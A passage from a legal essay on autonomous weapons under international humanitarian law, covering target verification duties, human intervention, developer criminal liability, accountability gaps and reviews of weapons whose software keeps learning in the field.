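Sari replies that the ICRC must explain which part of verification it means. Matching a signal to a library at a required level of confidence is partly a technical task and partly what Article 57 demands, so he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the two. He also argues that if people must complete every legal determination before activation, and nobody can identify the actual target by then, no AWS could be used lawfully. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion. The ICRC doesn't, so on his argument it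 would have to give up the absolute ban on delegation.

The ICRC could reply that people make the legal determination when they decide that anything matching a given profile, in a given area and within a given hour, is a lawful target, and that finding the match is a technical task. For a Harpy over the sea, the ICRC and Sari would then be describing the same division of labour in different words. This reply is weaker for a weapon that must distinguish a troop truck from a farmer's truck, because finding the match then requires judgement about context.

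Sari reads Article 57 as placing duties on planners without restricting the instruments they use to fulfil them. But planners must do everything feasible to verify a target, so, other things being equal, people must do any of the work that they could feasibly do more reliably than the machine. Sari would let a machine carry out all four elements only if it were reliable enough and the military benefit of using it outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. On that view, a commander could not leave verification to software merely because it is convenient.

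Sari's reading fits McFarland's account better than the ICRC's does. McFarland finds no explicit rule that people must carry out the targeting steps themselves, and the process he adopts continues after the weapon is fired, with monitoring and possible cancellation. But Sari sometimes asks whether the operator or "the autonomous system itself" must discharge the duty, whereas McFarland holds that machines have no duties. On his account, planners use the software to verify the target, and they are responsible for choosing software that is good enough. Where no one can contact the munition after launch, McFarland's view that human decisions move to an earlier time leads to the ICRC's practical conclusion that planners must judge proportionality before launch or not launch at all.

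### The UN draft

States have been discussing a definition of AWS in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Sari reports that the group's draft of 5 June 2026 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. The draft excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. It would cover a Harpy sent to search for radars, but not a missile fired at a radar the crew had already found. The draft also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this could mean that a human must make the assessment or only be responsible for it.

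In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

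## Who owes the duties, and what they must still be able to do

A crew that has launched a Harpy may be unable to call it off. In his 2022 article on minimum levels of human intervention, McFarland considers how far IHL allows people to give up the ability to intervene. He answers that they must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally bear in the operation. How much that is depends on who the person is and what the law requires of them.

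For McFarland, the duties fall on those who plan or decide upon an attack and those who conduct it, whom he holds to the duty of constant care. This is his reading of Article 57(1), though a natural one. To meet their duties, these people need to know enough about the attack, how the weapon behaves and how it interacts with targets and surroundings, and they must be able to change what the weapon does when circumstances require it.

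Information about an attack and the means to stop it are of little use separately. A watch officer with a clear radar picture and a switch that stops the ship's gun has both. An operator whose video arrives 40 seconds late has a switch but can't tell when to use it, while an analyst who spots a school bus on a satellite image may have no link to the weapon. A formal power to approve strikes isn't enough either. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, cites a source who told +972 Magazine about reviewing people in Gaza marked by Lavender, an Israeli system that nominates targets. The source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender only recommends targets, so it isn't an AWS, but an officer who can refuse a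 strike and knows almost nothing about it still fails McFarland's condition.

### How much risk is too much

With a manual weapon, the responsible person's task is mainly to operate it in a certain way. An autonomous weapon's control system takes over part of the operator's role, so McFarland instead describes the person's task as risk management, which means "monitoring for and responding to developments which would unacceptably increase the risk" of violating IHL.

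He considers some of these risks specific to AWS. The control software is complex and its behaviour is hard to foresee. Automated systems tend to fail in situations their developers did not build them for. And a weapon may go into "runaway failure" if no person can intervene. Suppose a gun's software starts misidentifying ambulances as missile launchers and fires every ten seconds. If an operator takes 25 seconds to notice and cut the power, the gun will already have fired three times. If nobody can cut the power, it may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. In the book, McFarland discusses runaway failure alongside the Patriot air-defence system, whose crewed batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003.

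A commander can use the risk test to compare missions. Twenty minutes of searching with a working radio link is less risky than three hours without one. But the test gives no figure for "unacceptably", so the commander can't use it to decide whether three hours without a link is too risky. Bo likewise finds no agreement on whether a 50% error rate, or a 70% one, would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, similarly note that nobody has settled whether a "high" level of certainty in target verification means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

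Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, including McFarland, write that the law requires users to be reasonably confident about how an AWS will operate before they deploy it. A commander who has no idea what the weapon will do therefore fails to meet this minimum requirement before any weighing of risk begins.

McFarland also warns against setting the standard for intervention too high. Some provisions of IHL seem to demand a great deal of it, but states have tolerated some missiles that armed forces can't steer in flight, and land and sea mines that they leave unsupervised for long periods. The missile is a good precedent for a weapon that finds its target within a minute or two, since little can change in that time.

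Mines are a worse precedent, because States have sometimes set treaty limits on weapons that stay dangerous long after anyone can control them. A Hague convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines altogether for its parties. McFarland's test lacks a threshold like the one-hour rule, which States negotiated rather than derived from general principles.

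ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to enact a firmer rule for AWS, a "statutory floor" on human involvement in lethal engagement decisions. Officials could check compliance with a floor more easily than they could check a judgement about risk. But a uniform floor might require as much human involvement from a crew defending a ship in empty seas as from one attacking a town. The Pentagon's revised directive takes another approach. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, reads it as preventing the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That rules out the worst cases, but somebody must still decide how long a weapon may operate and over how large an area.

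In a 2023 article, McFarland proposed treating IHL compliance as constrained optimisation, an engineering term for finding the best result within fixed limits. Engineers could then design a weapon around the legal limits, though a person would still have to decide where each limit lies.

### What developers decide and what they owe

McFarland holds that developers make decisions that shape attacks. That alone doesn't mean Article 57 binds them, let alone that a court could convict them of a war crime.

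According to Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), McFarland and McCormack hold in *Mind the Gap* that programmers may control particular actions and effects of a weapon as well as the general range of what it can do.

McFarland is more restrained about duties. In the 2022 article, he advises developers and potential operators to consider the risk factors when making decisions about legal compliance. That is sensible advice, but it isn't a claim that a careless developer breaches Article 57. A reader could infer more from his earlier statement that responsibility passes along with control. If "responsibility" there meant legal duty, a software company would be legally required to take precautions in the decisions it makes.

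The Protocol places these duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and an engineer who trained a recognition program in 2024 did neither for an attack that an army launched in 2029. She may not even have known which army would buy the program. Her position would be different if she were at the air base the night before the raid, adding a new type of truck to the target profile. Bo notes that programmers of autonomous weapons may have to update a system or change its target parameters before or during an operation. An engineer who does that is deciding part of what the force will attack. Whether Article 57 applies to her should depend on her part in the attack, and it's hard to see why working for a contractor should exempt her.

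Ordinarily, planners keep the duties even though developers make some of the choices. Sari and Evans accept this consequence, and hold that a commander who relies on a system without adequate reassurance that it works lawfully has failed in those duties. Commanders can rely on other people's expertise instead of testing the software themselves, but they must find out whether anyone competent has tested it for conditions like those they face.

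### The obstacles to convicting a developer

*Mind the Gap* gives the developer's larger role as a reason criminal liability might arise, then sets out the difficulties in existing statutes and case law. In *Accountability*, the seventh chapter of his book, McFarland (2020) works through the elements of a war crime within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute.

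Timing is a difficulty because a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, and developers often finish their work in peacetime. Peretko (2015), in *The Act of Killing*, cites *Mind the Gap* for the point that developing weapons in peacetime, or in the lead-up to a war, does not coincide in time with the conflict as required.

Bo replies that programmers may write or upgrade the software during the war, and that their control may in a sense continue after they stop programming, when their decisions take effect on the battlefield. The point about upgrades is sound, and it matters more as armies come to treat weapons like other software that needs regular updates. The idea of continuing control is less convincing, because a programmer who retired before the war began is no longer doing anything, even if her code is still running.

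The prosecutor must also show that the developer's conduct falls under one of the Statute's modes of participation. McFarland's book covers the four in the table. The last column lists the difficulties in applying each mode to a developer who never wanted to harm civilians.

| Mode of participation | What the prosecutor must show | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Committing the crime personally, Article 25(3)(a) | The developer directed an attack against civilians | Somebody else launched the weapon, perhaps years later |
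| Committing it through another person, Article 25(3)(a) | The developer used another person, guilty or innocent, to carry out the crime | Developers seldom control the officer who launches the weapon, and the weapon isn't a person |
| Contributing to a common criminal purpose, Article 25(3)(d) | A group meant to commit the crime and the developer intentionally contributed | An ordinary weapons programme has no such purpose |
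| Aiding or abetting, Article 25(3)(c) | The developer helped with the crime, for the purpose of facilitating it | The developer had no such purpose, and an officer who made an honest mistake committed no crime to assist |

Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, discusses joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal developed for groups with a common criminal purpose. Aiding and abetting seems to fit a supplier better. In the *Zyklon B* case of 1946, which McFarland cites, a British military court convicted two executives who had supplied poison gas to the SS knowing that it would be used to kill people. The Yugoslavia tribunal later accepted that assistance can come before the crime, which eases the problem of timing. The tribunal also required only knowledge, whereas the Rome Statute refers to acting "for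 the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

In *Zyklon B*, though, the customer was murdering people on purpose. The hard case for autonomous weapons is when everyone meant to hit a rocket launcher but the weapon hit a greenhouse, because there is then no guilty officer whom the developer could have helped.

The remaining issue is the developer's state of mind, because Article 30 of the Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The developer whose software learned to recognise netting instead of launchers did neither. A developer who saw in testing that the software regularly picked out greenhouses, and hid the results, comes much closer to meeting the requirement. Even then, it's debatable whether tolerating a known fault amounts to *intentionally* directing an attack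 against civilians, as the crime requires.

Whether recklessness suffices may depend on the court. Bo reports that the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for the equivalent crime under Additional Protocol I, but that lawyers still dispute whether it suffices under the Rome Statute. Negligence does not suffice under either. In his book, McFarland discusses the Statute's default mental element and then recommends ways to accommodate AWS, so he evidently thinks the present rules could be improved.

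McFarland therefore treats developers' criminal liability as possible in principle but difficult to establish. A programmer who builds a weapon to massacre civilians could well be guilty, but a careless one probably isn't, at least before the ICC.

### Whether this leaves an accountability gap

McFarland nevertheless rejects the claim that autonomy would create an "accountability gap" and make the law ineffective. His view is easier to accept if it is about the law as a whole rather than about finding someone responsible for every death.

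In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller (2023) gives one reason for accepting it. He argues that such a gap already exists. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, honestly mistaking it for an enemy tank, commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions. So autonomous weapons make things worse only if they leave a larger gap than human soldiers do, and Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets.

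Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison cleanly. Good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to a new battlefield. The more fundamental problem is that people and machines make their errors together. A worker mislabels some training pictures, the software learns the mistake, and an officer in a hurry trusts the result. Counting that as either a human error or a machine error would be arbitrary. Bo is right about this, although the lack of statistics also makes it hard to show that the gap will grow.

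Heller is still right that the law of war crimes does not generally punish honest mistakes, but Bo objects to treating that as inevitable. She wants lawyers to reconsider who performs the criminal act when control is spread over many people, and expects more attention to omissions, such as failing to supervise a weapon. She also expects the focus to shift from intent to knowledge and risk, and causation to depend on what developers and users could foresee. These are largely arguments about how the law should change, and they fit McFarland's picture of decisions spread along a chain of people better than the present Statute does.

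Bo fears that if the law doesn't change, courts will blame whoever was nearest. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US safety board found failings by both the safety driver and the company. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of Uber ended without charges. In a war crimes trial, the operator at the screen could end up in the same position as that driver.

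States are easier to hold responsible, at least in principle. McFarland finds that autonomy would not greatly affect the law of State responsibility, and Pacholska also sees no unique issues there. Gerald Mako disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), arguing that it becomes difficult to attribute a weapon's unpredictable actions to a State. McFarland's view is more convincing because Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and launching the weapon is such an act, however unpredictably the weapon then behaves.

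Mako's argument about enforcement is stronger, since victims may face State immunity and classified evidence. McFarland himself doubts that State responsibility can restrain violations on its own, and he surveys alternatives based on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) develops one for autonomous weapons, which might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly.

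### Reaching developers before the weapon is used

McFarland ends his chapter on accountability with weapons reviews, which he values as a *prospective* measure. Criminal trials and compensation come after the harm, but a State that reviews the targeting software can reject a developer's choice of training data or matching threshold before a planner has to rely on it.

Sari and Evans show how much can escape such a review in the United Kingdom, where companies increasingly build military AI with private money and then offer it to the armed forces. IHL does not generally require those companies to design lawful products. British law makes it a crime to help somebody commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol. This covers company staff, but the offences concern how people use a system, not how they design it. Article 36 doesn't apply to a firm that develops a weapon independently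 of government. It also concerns only the legality of use, so a State may develop and own a weapon that it could never lawfully use.

Sari and Evans argue that a program that only advises a commander falls outside Article 36 because it is neither a weapon nor a means or method of warfare. They think it might count as a method if other weapons struck the targets it nominated without any further decision. But an advisory program may shape an attack just as much, particularly if the commander spends only 20 seconds on each recommendation.

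Late reviews also mean that by the time the Ministry of Defence's lawyers see a finished product, fixing it may be expensive and the armed forces may want it badly. Sari and Evans fear that officials will then have to choose between a costly redesign and risking a violation. They want the ministry to decide what the law requires, turn that into performance requirements and tell companies early. The section on ethics and law in the ministry's main directive on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and the directive leaves developers to get their own legal advice. Sari and Evans's proposal fits McFarland's account well, because the duties remain with the State, which can write them into a contract that binds the developer.

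### Weapons that go on learning

Reviewers assess a particular version of a weapon's software. In their 2023 article, McFarland and Zena Assaad consider weapons whose software keeps learning in the field, and so may no longer be the version the reviewers approved. They set aside software that learns only during development, because its behaviour stays fixed once the armed forces start to use it.

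Article 36 covers the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon. On a plain reading, reviewers would have to anticipate, before deployment, everything legally significant that the weapon might learn. McFarland and Assaad think this may be impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems, because there are too many combinations of events and responses to test. Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. But a review is supposed to prevent unlawful use, and a weapon that learns something dangerous between reviews would operate unreviewed until the next one.

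McFarland and Assaad accept later reviews only if each one covers what the weapon does now and whatever it might reasonably learn to do before the next review. The reviewers need to be confident that the weapon won't learn to do more than that, which will probably mean building limits into its learning process.

They also distinguish improvements that need no new review from changes that do. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is pursuing the same goal more efficiently and needs no new review. If it learns to fire closer to civilians than the reviewers assumed, it does need one, even though that may also help it destroy the target. The need for review depends on the legal risk, which can rise even when the weapon's goal stays the same. For example, a weapon built to destroy army trucks could learn that they are easiest to hit when they slow down beside a market,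 which would make it far more dangerous to the people shopping there.

Even a sound review schedule might be hard to keep. Each weapon could learn different things from its own experience, so an army with 200 of them on a monthly schedule would need 200 reviews a month, some of them near the front. McFarland and Assaad mention research into systems that report their own changes, but they expect automated checks to solve only part of the problem. They also find little evidence that most parties to the Protocol carry out even ordinary weapons reviews. If the developers can't say what a weapon might learn over the next month, reviewers can't approve it for that month, and the State must shorten the interval or restrict or switch off the learning.
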